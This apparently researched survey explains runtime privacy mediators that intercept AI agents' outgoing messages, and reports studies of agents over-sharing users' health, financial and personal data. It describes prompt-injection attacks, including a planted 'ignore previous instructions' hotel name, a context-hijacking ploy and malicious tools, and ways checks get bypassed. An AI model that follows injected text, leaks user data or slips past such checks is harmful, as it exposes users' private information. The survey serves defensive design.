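# Runtime privacy mediators for AI agents: how outgoing messages are intercepted, judged and reduced

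## What is a runtime privacy mediator, and why would an agent need one?

A runtime privacy mediator is software that sits between an AI agent and the parties it communicates with. It holds each outgoing message, compares the contents with what the recipient needs, and then releases the message, sends a reduced version or blocks it. "Runtime" means that this happens while the agent works, rather than during model training or in a later audit. Most systems of this kind date from 2025 and 2026.

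*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the everyday example of a user who asks an assistant about next Thursday's weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The assistant sends a weather service the hospital's full name and street address as the location. The forecast is correct, but the company behind the weather service now holds a query that points to a cancer patient, even though nobody attacked the system. A working mediator would have intercepted the query and replaced the hospital's name and address with "New York, NY", which would have returned much the same forecast.

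### How an agent's messages leave the machine

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent runs such a model in a loop until the task is done. In each round, the model receives the task and everything that has happened so far, then proposes a next step. A program called the harness carries out the step and gives the result back to the model as more text. Xie and Li (2026) write in *OCELOT* that "the LLM only proposes; the harness executes." The harness also runs the loop, reads the files and contacts the outside world. Claude Code and OpenAI Codex are commercial examples. The harness usually runs on the user's machine, while the model runs on its provider's servers and is therefore called a remote model.

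Most proposed steps that reach outside the agent are tool calls, each consisting of a tool's name and a set of arguments. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Under MCP, each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields it accepts. A weather tool's schema might have a location field that accepts any text. Both a city and the full address of a cancer hospital fit that field, so the schema doesn't prevent an agent from sending the address when the city would be enough.

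A destination is any party that receives a message, such as a tool, a website, a log, another agent or a person. The provider of the remote model is also a destination. A mediator works at trust boundaries, where data passes from one party's control to that of another party the user trusts differently.

With a chatbot, a developer could enforce privacy in one place by filtering the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Agents That Know Too Much*, that this is not enough for agents. Sensitive data can leave through the queries an agent writes, the arguments it passes to tools, the notes it saves to memory and the messages it exchanges with other agents, all before there is a final answer to filter. In the weather case, a filter would find nothing wrong with the final answer, because it is a forecast shown to the person whose illness should stay private.

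### What counts as too much

The weather case is easy because the tool clearly works with less information. It illustrates data minimization, the principle from data-protection law that one should disclose no more than the purpose requires. Harder cases need a theory of which disclosures are appropriate, and nearly all the work on agents uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. Five parameters describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared (the "transmission principle").

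*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the parameters with a patient who phones a health care provider to book an appointment. The patient is the sender, the provider is the recipient, the information is a phone number and a medical history, and the terms include the purpose of the call and the law on medical records. If only the recipient changes, from the clinic to a restaurant where the same person is booking a table, sharing the medical history becomes a violation. A fixed list of forbidden words therefore can't do a mediator's job, since the name of a cancer hospital, for example, belongs in a message to the user's health insurer but not in a weather query.

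The theory does not supply a complete set of rules, and Lan and colleagues concede that one may be out of reach because social norms are subjective, vary between groups and change over time. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how far people differ. It collected 3,516 judgments from 599 people on messages that agents had drafted, and two people looking at the same message agreed about 78% of the time on whether it leaked something private. Any mediator or model therefore has to meet a standard that people themselves do not fully agree on.

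### How often agents over-share

Over-sharing means sending a destination more personal data, or more exact data, than the task needs. Li and Xu measured it before building their own mediator. They wrote 20 ordinary requests that contain personal details, such as a question about the weather near a doctor's office or an email asking a manager for a day off, and marked which details each tool needed. They then gave each request to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B under two different prompts, for a total of 120 calls. One was a standard helpful prompt, and the other told the model to minimize personal data and gave concrete examples.

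Under the standard prompt, between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls carried at least one unnecessary personal detail. Under explicit privacy instructions the range was still 36% to 76%. Some of the details are startling. All three models, asked to write to the manager, mentioned "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs." All three gave a calendar entry a title that named both couples counseling and the therapist. Five of the requests defeated the privacy prompt altogether, among them searches about addiction and bankruptcy and directions from home to a rehabilitation clinic. (In some of these the secret is very nearly the query itself, and it is hard to see what a perfectly clean call would look like.)

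The study is small: the published percentages suggest only about 16 to 27 tool calls per model under each prompt, so a single call changes a rate by four to six percentage points. Li and Xu chose requests that contained personal details, so the rates don't describe everything an assistant does in a day. They also decided themselves what counted as over-sharing. They included a case where one model sent a user's Social Security number and income to an accountant, though accountants often need both.

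The larger problem is that all three models came out in 2024 and were several generations old when the paper appeared in August 2026. Tamber and colleagues tested newer models on 200 scenarios, again with and without a prompt that stressed privacy. The table lists Li and Xu's figures for the three older models, followed by Tamber and colleagues' figures for three 2026 models.

| Model | Standard prompt | Privacy prompt |
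|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 30.3% |

Some of the improvement from the top of the table to the bottom probably reflects two years of progress, but the two halves measure different things. The upper rows give the share of tool calls that included any detail the tool didn't need, while the lower rows give the share of drafted actions that two judge models, using the human annotations, classified as leaks. Tamber and colleagues also kept only scenarios in which other models had leaked information, which raises the rates in the lower rows by an unknown amount.

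Other tests of 2026 models report much higher rates, with the same complication. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with six applications, including a messenger, a calendar and a to-do list. On average, the agents disclosed something they should have withheld in 67.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although both completed most of the tasks. An automated search had selected scenarios likely to provoke leaks, so Goel and Gurevych treat the numbers as a ranking of agents rather than an estimate of leak rates in real use. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found rates from 32.5% to 94.4% on agents as recent as GPT-6 Astra, also using tasks selected because another agent had leaked on them. Over-sharing therefore persists in models newer than those of 2024, and its rate varies widely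 between models. None of these studies shows how common it is in ordinary use.

### A check outside the model, or a better model?

Li and Xu argue from their 120 calls that the same training that makes a model helpful also pushes it to put all the context it has into a tool's arguments. Because instructions do not fix this, they conclude that the correction must act on the model's output. That conclusion doesn't follow, because they tested prompts and different training might also fix the problem.

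A better argument for an outside check is that every message passes through the harness anyway, so a rule enforced there applies however the model arrived at the message. This matters most when the model goes wrong for reasons its developer did not foresee, such as a prompt injection, in which the model obeys text on a web page as if its user had written it. For this reason, Xie and Li treat the remote model as untrusted and any tool call it proposes as a request that still needs approval. There is also some direct evidence that the position of the check matters. In form-filling tests in *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents given privacy instructions still disclosed unauthorized data in 77% of the tasks they completed, while a separate check just before submission removed over 96% of such disclosures.

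*PrivAct* (2026) argues instead that models should be trained to protect privacy, because runtime checks often need separate control for each scenario and give attackers more to target. If training worked well enough, a mediator would have few leaks left to catch. Several groups have shown since 2025 that training does help.

Lan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. They generated about 700 synthetic examples, each with a task, a set of required items and a set of restricted items, all mixed together in the material the model sees. An answer in the correct format earns

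$$R = \frac{\text{required items present}}{\text{all required items}} - \frac{\text{restricted items present}}{\text{all restricted items}}$$

An answer with every required item and half of the restricted ones therefore scores 0.5, as does an answer with half of the required items and nothing restricted. On the held-out test examples, the share of answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B that included everything required and nothing restricted rose from 29.7% to 48.4%. On PrivacyLens, an older benchmark of agents that use tools, the same model's leak rate fell from 50.3% to 33.7%. The gains are uneven, though. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that the method left Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged, at 18.5% compared with 18.2% before. The score also depends on matching keywords, so it can miss a paraphrase of a restricted item.

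*It Takes Two* (2026) begins from a definition of the ideal. Let $A$ be the information a task $T$ allows the model to disclose and $D$ the information it does not. A perfectly behaved model $\pi$ would satisfy

$$\pi(\cdot \mid A, D, T) = \pi(\cdot \mid A, T)$$

which means that its answers would be exactly as probable with the restricted data in view as without it. To approach this, the method uses self-distillation: the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has extra text to work from. There are two such copies. One reads explanations of why each allowed item serves the task, the other reads explanations of why each restricted item should stay out, and training pulls the model toward answers that both copies find likely. With Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct answers on Lan and colleagues' test rose from 26.0% to 57.3%, where reinforcement learning on the same model reached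 only 26.9%. The evaluation covered final responses only, however, and left leaks through tool calls unexplored. Tool calls are the channel in the weather example.

The small models that Tamber and colleagues trained on human judgments came closest to the leading systems. Their version of the 4-billion-parameter model Nemotron-3-Nano leaked in 17.8% of scenarios under the privacy prompt, close to GPT-5.5's 14.5%. But it left out information the task needed in 55.5% of scenarios, compared with 17.5% for GPT-5.5.

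Training lowers the rate of leaks, sometimes by a lot, but so far it has not brought the rate near zero or put a limit on it. An outside check is not automatically better. Goel and Gurevych used a separate filter model that read each drafted message and deleted what looked private, without being given the task. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages that kept all the required information dropped from 63.3% to 22.5%. Simple privacy prompts on the same three agents left only slightly more leakage (12.5% to 15.4%) and made the messages more complete. A mediator that is not given a message's purpose will cut useful parts along with private ones, whereas the agent's own model at least has the task in its context. Lan and colleagues describe their training as potentially complementary to system-level defenses. That seems sensible, because a better model leaves the mediator fewer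 messages to repair, and the mediator handles the cases where the model fails.

### Two ancestors

The idea of placing a check outside the thing it checks is much older than language models. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described what became known as the reference monitor, a part of the operating system that checks every attempt by a program to reach a file or device against a record of what that program may do. He set three requirements. The monitor must be invoked on every access, programs must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can be sure it meets the first two.

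Agents make each of these harder to achieve. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) applies the first directly by requiring every protected access to pass a validation point, and adds that a real deployment needs evidence of where its entrances and exits are. The paper's evidence covers declared routes and is not claimed to list every effect a machine could have. Tampering also takes a new form, because the text of a message can sway a mediator that uses a language model to read it. Smallness may be the hardest to keep. To recognize that a hospital's name gives away a diagnosis, software needs either a long list of such names, which will have gaps, or a language model, which nobody can verify in Anderson's sense.

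The other ancestor is corporate data loss prevention, software that companies install on mail servers, web gateways and employees' laptops to stop confidential material from leaking. It scans outgoing traffic for patterns such as credit card numbers, or for passages that match registered documents, and blocks the message, holds it for review or encrypts it. A privacy mediator does much the same work at much the same point. But the hospital name "Memorial Sloan Kettering" matches no pattern for personal data, and Li and Xu say that Presidio and AWS Comprehend, two widely used detectors of personal information, miss this kind of clue. Even if a detector caught the name, the right decision would depend on whether the message was going to a weather service or to the hospital's own billing office.

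## Which messages have to pass through it?

A mediator can judge whether a message is appropriate for its recipient only if the message reaches the mediator. Agents send data out along several paths, and checking one leaves the others unchecked. Xie and Li mapped these paths for OCELOT, the mediator they built into the harness. They group messages into four channels by the trust relation between sender and receiver. The act channel, which carries outgoing data, splits into one path to the remote model and another to external destinations, making five paths in all.

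| Path | What it carries | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Act leg to the remote model | The task, file contents, earlier tool results | The model's provider |
| Act leg to external destinations | Tool calls and their arguments | Tools, websites, other agents, anyone with access to the logs |
| Observation channel | Tool results and web content coming in | The remote model, and so its provider |
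| Memory writes | Notes kept for later tasks | Any later task that can open the store, perhaps for another user |
| User channel | Answers and requests for confirmation | The user |

OCELOT applies the same checks to both act legs and the observation channel. It accounts for memory writes separately. It audits messages to the user but doesn't count them toward its limit on total leakage.

### What goes to the model's provider

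Messages to the remote model are easy to overlook, because the model feels like part of the assistant. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a debugging session in which an agent listed the programs running on a machine. The listing showed the full command behind one experiment, including a cloud access key that nobody had typed into the chat. The harness added the listing to the conversation, as it does with any tool result, and the key stayed there for later turns. A provider may retain, log or cache such text, and some consumer services train on it unless the user opts out. In 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

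Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, measured how often protected values reach the model provider when no mediator screens the requests. Their agents looked up similar past cases in memory and sent them to a remote model as examples. An agent that queried hospital records included at least one protected value, such as a patient identifier from an earlier case, in a request to the provider in 78.5% of trials. A shopping agent did so in every trial, though the researchers had designed those trials to provoke disclosure.

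A mediator that checks only tool calls misses all of this. Li and Xu put theirs between the agent and its tools. In the weather case, it would keep the hospital's name from the weather company, but the provider of a remote model would already have received the name in the user's request. Some designers accept this. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) treat traffic to the provider as internal to the agent and assume that the provider does not collude with an attacker. That assumption is sensible for a system meant to stop attackers, but a privacy mediator that adopts it does not limit what reaches the provider, the recipient that sees the most.

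### Tools, memory and the user

Most of the over-sharing described so far happens in messages to external destinations. Li and Xu put the number of tool calls per request at 5 to 20, and each call may go to a different company with its own data policy. If the mediator doesn't check these calls, masking data on its way to the model achieves little, because the harness can still send the real values to those companies.

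A tool's name doesn't always indicate who will read the message. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists calendar descriptions and group threads among the places where a private fact reaches too wide an audience. An agent that writes "couples counseling" into a calendar entry contacts only the calendar service, but everyone who shares the calendar can read the entry. A mediator that checks such messages therefore has to find out who can read them, which may mean looking up the calendar's sharing settings before it lets the entry through.

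Memory writes should pass through the mediator too, even though nobody else has read a note when the agent saves it. If a mediator strips a diagnosis from today's tool calls but lets the agent save it to memory, another task could load the note next month and send the diagnosis out. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that data stored during one user's task can resurface in another's, and they found no control that meets the need to delete or revoke stored data. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much private material an attacker could recover just by sending an agent carefully worded requests. Attacks on memory recovered nearly all of it, while attacks on document retrieval often recovered some but seldom all. Because a note's eventual readers can't be known in advance, OCELOT charges the note at the rate for the least trusted reader its rules allow.

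Users are entitled to their own data, but displaying an answer can also send that data to someone else. An answer may include an image whose web address contains private text, and an app that loads the image sends that address to whoever runs the server. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives formal proofs about agent defenses on the condition that showing a reply has no effect an attacker can observe, and it lists loading an image as an example of such an effect. A chat window that loads images automatically would break that condition even if a mediator had approved every tool call.

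### Why incoming data matters

One reason for a privacy mediator to inspect incoming data is prompt injection. A flight-search site's reply might include a line telling the agent to add the traveler's passport number to its next request. The number would leave in an outgoing message, but the instruction to send it came from incoming text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore also requires that a monitor approve each read before untrusted content enters the model's context. Xie and Li wrap incoming text as quoted data to make the model less likely to follow instructions in it.

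The other reason is that an "inward" message travels inward only as far as the harness. When an agent opens the user's medical portal, the record arrives on the user's machine, and the harness then sends it to the remote model. Xie and Li treat this as a new release to the model's provider and check it like any other outgoing message.

Experiments by Li and colleagues show what happens without such a check. They tested simple masking, which replaces private values with placeholders before the first request goes out. In the hospital tests, this cut exposure to at most 0.34% of trials. In the shopping tests, exposure remained at 6% with one remote model and 22.67% with another, because the search tool's results contained the original values and nothing masked them. A version of their own system that replaced whole fields, including those in returned results, cut both figures to 0.67%. A finer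 version that tried to replace only the sensitive words left exposure at 7% and 12%, so masking returned results helps only as far as the software recognizes what to hide.

Scanning incoming data also helps a mediator recognize private information in later outgoing messages. FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), lets an agent's reading tools run but scans their results for private records. When the agent later tries to write or share something, FlowSeal can compare the message with the records it found. A filter without that history would have to recognize a stranger's diagnosis from the outgoing text alone, which might paraphrase it.

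### Buying one flight

Xie and Li's running example uses nearly all of these paths. A user asks an agent for a flight from San Francisco to Boston tomorrow morning for less than $400, paid for with a saved card. Three items need protection: the user's legal name, date of birth and payment token, a string that stands for the card and can be used to charge it.

| Recipient | Legal name | Date of birth | Payment token |
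|---|---|---|---|
| Search broker | No | No | No |
| Airline | Yes, to issue the ticket | Yes, to issue the ticket | No |
| Payment processor | No | No | Yes |
| Model provider | No, if the harness fills it in | No, if the harness fills it in | No, if the harness fills it in |

The harness first sends the request to the remote model. The model needs the cities, the date, the price limit and the fact that a saved card exists, but none of the three protected items.

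The model then proposes a search, and the harness sends it to a travel broker. The broker can list fares without knowing who is flying, and Xie and Li count this message as free of sensitive content. But the price limit could help a seller by revealing the most a customer will pay, and the harness could avoid sending it by requesting all fares and discarding the expensive ones itself. The price limit isn't on Xie and Li's list of protected items, so OCELOT would let the agent send it.

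The broker's results come in through the observation channel. They contain nothing private about the user, but they are text from outside, so they might include instructions. The harness passes them to the model, which picks a flight.

To buy the ticket, the agent submits a passenger record to the airline. The airline needs the legal name and date of birth at this point, so the mediator should let both through unaltered, although it would have been right to stop the same two items on their way to the broker a minute earlier. Finally, the payment token goes to the payment processor. OCELOT's rules allow it to go nowhere else. If the agent put the token into the airline's form, the mediator would turn to the user instead of sending it. (A real processor might also want the cardholder's name, which the example leaves aside.)

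Xie and Li don't explain how the remote model could propose a purchase that includes the user's name and date of birth, when the one message to the model that they trace contains neither. The harness may have read the saved profile and forwarded it to the model. In that case, the provider now has both values, and the mediator should have treated the forwarding as a release. Or the model may have written placeholders that the harness filled in. Li and colleagues built their system this second way. The model writes a call with a code in place of the patient's identifier, and local software inserts the real identifier just before running the call. With that arrangement, the provider in Xie and Li's example would need none of the three items.

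After the purchase, the agent might also save the passenger record to memory to speed up the next booking, but the name and date of birth would then be available in tasks that have nothing to do with flying.

### AgentLeak: how much the final answer hides

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leakage on paths that an audit of final answers doesn't cover. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally among health care, finance, law and corporate work. Each gives the agents access to a store of private fields, typically 29, of which the task requires about three. An agent that schedules appointments, for example, needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. Pairs of domain experts decided which fields were necessary.

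Five models from 2024 worked through the scenarios: Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In each of the 4,979 valid runs, the model did the task once as a single agent and once as a pair, with a coordinator delegating to a worker. A channel counted as leaking if at least one unnecessary field appeared on it. The detection software looked for planted markers and known formats such as Social Security numbers, and a judge model looked for paraphrases. On a labeled test set, markers and formats alone caught 18% of leaks, and adding the judge raised this to 93%.

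AgentLeak distinguishes seven channels. Xie and Li say their channels add up to the same seven but don't say which corresponds to which, so the table matches them by definition. The percentages are for the two-agent runs, except where the table mentions a sample.

| AgentLeak channel | Closest path in OCELOT | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | User channel | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Act leg to external destinations | 68.8% |
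| Tool inputs | Act leg to external destinations | 62% to 86%, by model (sample) |
| Tool outputs | Observation channel | Case study only |
| Shared memory | Memory writes | 46.7% |
| System logs | Act leg to external destinations | Higher than tool inputs (sample) |
| Generated files and stored records | Memory writes, or external destinations if shared | Case study only |

None of AgentLeak's seven channels covers messages sent to the remote model, so the benchmark doesn't measure what the provider receives. Only final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory have results from all the runs, so the evidence for the other channels is thinner. The figures for tool inputs and logs come from 100 scenarios per model.

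Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final answer from 43.2% of runs to 27.2%. But when El Yagoubi and colleagues also counted leaks in memory and in messages between agents, 68.9% of the two-agent runs had at least one. In 41.7% of these runs, the final answer was clean but another channel leaked. They present this figure as the share of violations that an output-only audit misses, but it is a share of all two-agent runs. Such an audit would miss about 60% of the runs that leaked, which strengthens their case against checking only the output.

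Defenses that covered only some channels still let data leak through the others. In a set of scenarios without attacks, a filter on final outputs cut leaks there from 48% to 1%, but leakage through agent messages and memory stayed at 31%. A prototype that covered only those internal channels cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% and left external leakage at about 8%. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where the agents had good reason to share data.

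How alarming the 68.8% is depends on what counts as a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that unnecessary sharing between two agents in one system violates a data-minimization policy but may not reveal anything to an outsider. If both agents run in the same harness and use the same provider, the data may not reach anyone new, but if the worker belongs to another company, the same message discloses the data to that company.

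The rate also varies a good deal with the setup. In smaller tests of four agent frameworks without attacks, messages between agents leaked in 28% to 35% of runs. The attacks in the main experiment can't explain the difference, although El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute it to them, because the attack-free scenarios in that experiment leaked at 69.3%. But for all five models and all four domains, there was more leakage between agents than in final outputs. In *AgentSCOPE* (2026), which tested seven models, the vast majority of privacy violations likewise occurred at intermediate stages, which a check on the final output doesn't cover.

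### Clicks, filters and scrolling

The disclosures so far have all been text or data that a mediator could read, but an agent that operates a web browser can also disclose information through its actions. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recently divorced person with diabetes who wants affordable glucose test strips. One agent types "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" into a shop's search box. Another types only "glucose test strips" but then clicks a filter for divorce-party supplies. The shop learns about the divorce either way, but a filter that inspects typed text would catch only the first agent. The command for a click may contain only the number of an element on the page, so a mediator would also need the content of that element to determine what the click reveals.

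To see how often this happens, Roh and colleagues wrote 180 shopping tasks for Amazon and eBay, each mixing relevant and irrelevant personal details. They ran every task on the live sites with two agent frameworks, Browser-Use and AutoGen, and three OpenAI models, for 1,080 runs in total. A judge model then checked each action for irrelevant details that an observer could pick up.

Their headline result is that agents over-share five times as much through actions as through typed text. That ratio comes from GPT-4o using Browser-Use on Amazon, which made 905 explicit disclosures through actions and 182 through text. With AutoGen the ratio was larger, at 223 to 4 on Amazon and 342 to 46 on eBay, but with Browser-Use on eBay there were more disclosures through text (58) than through actions (28). The headline ratio also excludes implicit disclosures, such as typing "single mom." In the Amazon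 runs with Browser-Use, 325 of these came through text and 45 through actions, and including them lowers the ratio from five to about two. Some of the "irrelevant details" were also fairly innocent, such as a preference for Bluetooth. The exact ratio therefore means little, but a mediator that reads only typed text would clearly miss a large share of what these agents disclosed.

More parties can observe behavior, too. The shop sees what an agent types into its search box, and other companies' tracking scripts may also record clicks and page visits. Roh and colleagues cite separate work showing that someone who watches only network traffic can infer traits such as health conditions from which sites an agent visits and when.

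In a small trial with 13 of the shopping personas, instructing the agent to avoid irrelevant information raised the over-sharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%, perhaps because the instruction drew the model's attention to those details. Removing the irrelevant details from the request before the agent started worked better and raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. A mediator that checks messages to the remote model could also remove them. If the divorce were left out, nothing would prompt the model to click on a filter for it. The diabetes is harder to hide because the shop has to know that the customer wants glucose test strips.

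## Where is it installed, and which messages can it miss?

Designers have put mediators in five places. At the earliest, the mediator acts before the agent has read the private data, as when details are removed from the shopping requests. The place determines how much information the mediator has when it judges a message, and which messages reach it. Mediation is complete, in the sense of Anderson's first requirement, when no message can bypass the mediator.

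| Position | What the mediator can read | What it misses | What makes its coverage complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in front of the user's data | The data and its source; in some designs the task | Who will receive the data; anything the agent learns elsewhere | The agent has no other way to read the data |
| Hook in the harness, just before a tool call runs | Tool name, arguments and schema; the task, if the harness passes it on | Requests to the model's provider; whatever a tool does once it is running | Every tool goes through the hook and does only what its arguments state |
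| Gateway for MCP traffic | Calls to MCP tools, their schemas and results | Built-in tools, shell commands, direct web requests | The agent can reach tools and the network only through the gateway |
| Browser adapter | Web addresses, form fields, contents of web requests | Other programs; what a click or page visit implies | The agent acts only through that browser |
| Network proxy outside the agent's process | Destination and raw bytes, if it can decrypt them | The task, the data's origin, local files and memory | The operating system blocks every other way onto the network |

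### In front of the user's data

*PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested agents on 1,182 cases and counted those in which an agent read data outside the task's scope and then disclosed private information in reply to a test question designed to elicit it. The share ranged from 5.3% for a small Llama model to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. One reason to start filtering this early is that a filter between the data and the agent would keep the agent from reading that material.

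In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) built an early filter of this kind to defend against an attack they call context hijacking. In their example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other side asks for the user's age and claims that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the user reveals everything. A model that can see the user's whole profile may accept this as a good reason to answer. With one such message, the share of private data that a Gemini Ultra agent protected fell from 94% to 45%.

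AirGapAgent divides the work between two language models. Before any contact with the third party, a "minimizer" reads the task $t$ and the user's data $U$ and selects the fields that the task needs. A conversational model $A$ then answers the third party's question $q$ with only those fields available:

$$U_{\min} = M(t, U), \qquad \text{answer} = A(q, t, U_{\min})$$

The question $q$ doesn't appear in the first equation, so its wording can't change which fields get through. An attacker can still fool the conversational model, but can extract at most $U_{\min}$. Under the same attack, this design protected 97% of the private data. If a legitimate third party needs more, as when a doctor asks about a patient's lifestyle, the agent can ask the user to approve the extra field.

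Bagdasarian and colleagues tested AirGapAgent in a simple setting, where each synthetic user had 26 labelled fields and each conversation consisted of one question and one answer. They generated the labels for what each task needed automatically. In *Guardian Agent Flow*, Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues (2026) adapted AirGapAgent to a current model and ran it on 453 PrivacyLens cases. It leaked in 19.7% of cases, compared with 35.0% for an ordinary agent, but the share of helpful actions also fell, from 86.0% to 73.4%. The share that were both helpful and free of leaks rose only from 52.0% to 54.7%. Yang and colleagues' own mediator, which rewrites outgoing messages, leaked in 16.6% of cases and was helpful in 82.9%. However, they wrote the AirGapAgent adaptation themselves, and PrivacyLens doesn't include the hostile third party that AirGapAgent was designed to defend against.

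In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) kept the filter in the same position, but while AirGapAgent can only pass or withhold a field, their "data abstraction firewall" can also make it less exact. A home address becomes "departing from the Paris area," and an age becomes "adult." When the assistant looks something up in the user's records, the firewall receives the record and a set of rules for the domain, such as travel planning, and passes on a reduced version. It does not receive the assistant's query or anything the outside agent has written. A language model wrote the rules beforehand from sample conversations, some ordinary and some containing attacks.

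Abdelnabi and colleagues considered filtering the assistant's outgoing messages but rejected the idea. By the time the assistant drafts a reply, its context already contains the other party's messages, so a filter working in that context would be exposed to the same persuasion that shaped the draft. This is a strong argument against a filter that reads the conversation. It is weaker against one that receives only the user's task, the recipient's name and the draft, though an attacker who controls the assistant might still get it to write a draft that misleads the filter. The argument doesn't apply to a fixed rule, such as one that allows a payment token to go only to the payment processor, because persuasion can't change the rule.

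A second firewall converts the outside agent's incoming message into a fixed set of fields, such as price per night or star rating, and ordinary code then discards anything that doesn't fit. Names become codes, so the assistant would see a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" only as "hotel_3." The table gives the results for GPT-5 on travel planning, where the privacy attacks tried to extract data and the security attacks tried to steer the assistant's choices or actions.

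| Firewalls in use | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Language conversion only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

When only the user's data was filtered, and not the incoming messages, nearly three in ten privacy attacks succeeded. The assistant still needed some private data to do its work, and an attacker could persuade it to share that data. With both firewalls, the assistant covered 95.6% of what a good travel plan required, compared with 96.6% without them. Abdelnabi and colleagues derived the rules partly from attacks in the same benchmark, which may make the results look better than they should. A closed set of fields is also practical only where the subject of the conversation is known in advance.

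The bigger problem with this position is that the filter has to act before anyone knows where the data will go. In the flight example, the airline needs the traveler's exact date of birth, but the search broker should not get it. If the filter releases the date, any later message can contain it. If the filter reduces the date to "adult," the airline can't issue the ticket. An input filter therefore works best for data that no step of the task requires. It also has to run somewhere the user trusts. AirGapAgent's minimizer is a language model, so if a provider hosts it, that provider receives the whole profile.

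### Inside the harness

A hook in the harness acts later, after the model writes a tool call but before the harness runs it. Li and Xu put ToolMinimize there, with adapters for three agent frameworks. By this point the recipient is known and the data is still in named fields, which makes it easier to examine than most of what agents write. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) points out that tool arguments and shared memory keep each value in its own field, while messages between agents put values in prose and often paraphrase them. The hook can also read the tool's schema. But it has access to the user's task only if the harness supplies it (Li and Xu made this optional and didn't use it in their benchmark), and it can trace where a value came from only if the harness has kept track.

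*Stop Means Stop* (2026) warns that any tool the developer forgets to wrap bypasses the check. *Metis* (Yu, 2026) reduces this risk by sending built-in tools, plug-ins and MCP tools through one registry and one permission gate. The gate gave the expected decision in all ten of Yu's test cases, which covered five ways of invoking a tool. Yu notes that Metis still relies on each tool to declare its effects correctly, and that its companion program for controlling the desktop runs outside the main process and needs its own gate.

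Error handling can also let a message past a hook. Many harnesses ignore errors from plug-ins so that one faulty plug-in can't stop all messages. In such a harness, if a privacy check raised an error to block a message, the message would still go out. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) therefore has each check return an explicit instruction to cancel, and converts any error in an enforcing check into a cancellation.

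None of this reveals what a tool does after it starts. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that claims to check whether a software patch is well formed, and does so, but then silently deletes a system file. The call contains only a file path, and the tool's output matches its description. A tool could upload the file in the same way. The tool itself doesn't have to be malicious. In other tests, Joos and Pradel hid harmful code in a project's test suite, where an agent would set it off by running the tests, as any programmer would.

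Without a defense, 99.4% of 340 such attacks on a coding agent succeeded. Some were aimed at stealing data and others at damaging the machine. AgentBouncer, which checks programs' requests to the operating system, reduced the success rate to 10.6%. Of five existing defenses, four did worse by 18 to 74 percentage points, and one matched it only by refusing so much that the agent could hardly complete any tasks. A privacy mediator can therefore rely on a hook for a tool with a narrow interface that accurately reflects what it does, such as a weather lookup, but not for a tool that runs arbitrary code.

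### At the MCP gateway or in the browser

An MCP gateway is a separate program through which calls to MCP tools pass. The agent can't easily alter it, which is an advantage over a hook. Son (2026) objects in *Governed MCP* that safety libraries usually run in the agent's own process, with the same privileges, so a compromised agent can switch them off. The gateway in *Causality Laundering* (2026) runs in its own process and checks every tool call before it reaches the tool. The paper's claim of complete mediation assumes that the gateway is installed as the only proxy between the agent and the tool server.

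For many agents, that assumption covers too little. Coding agents usually have a built-in shell that doesn't use MCP, and one shell command can send a file to a website. Even a gateway that handles every MCP call perfectly wouldn't receive that request, or requests to the model's provider.

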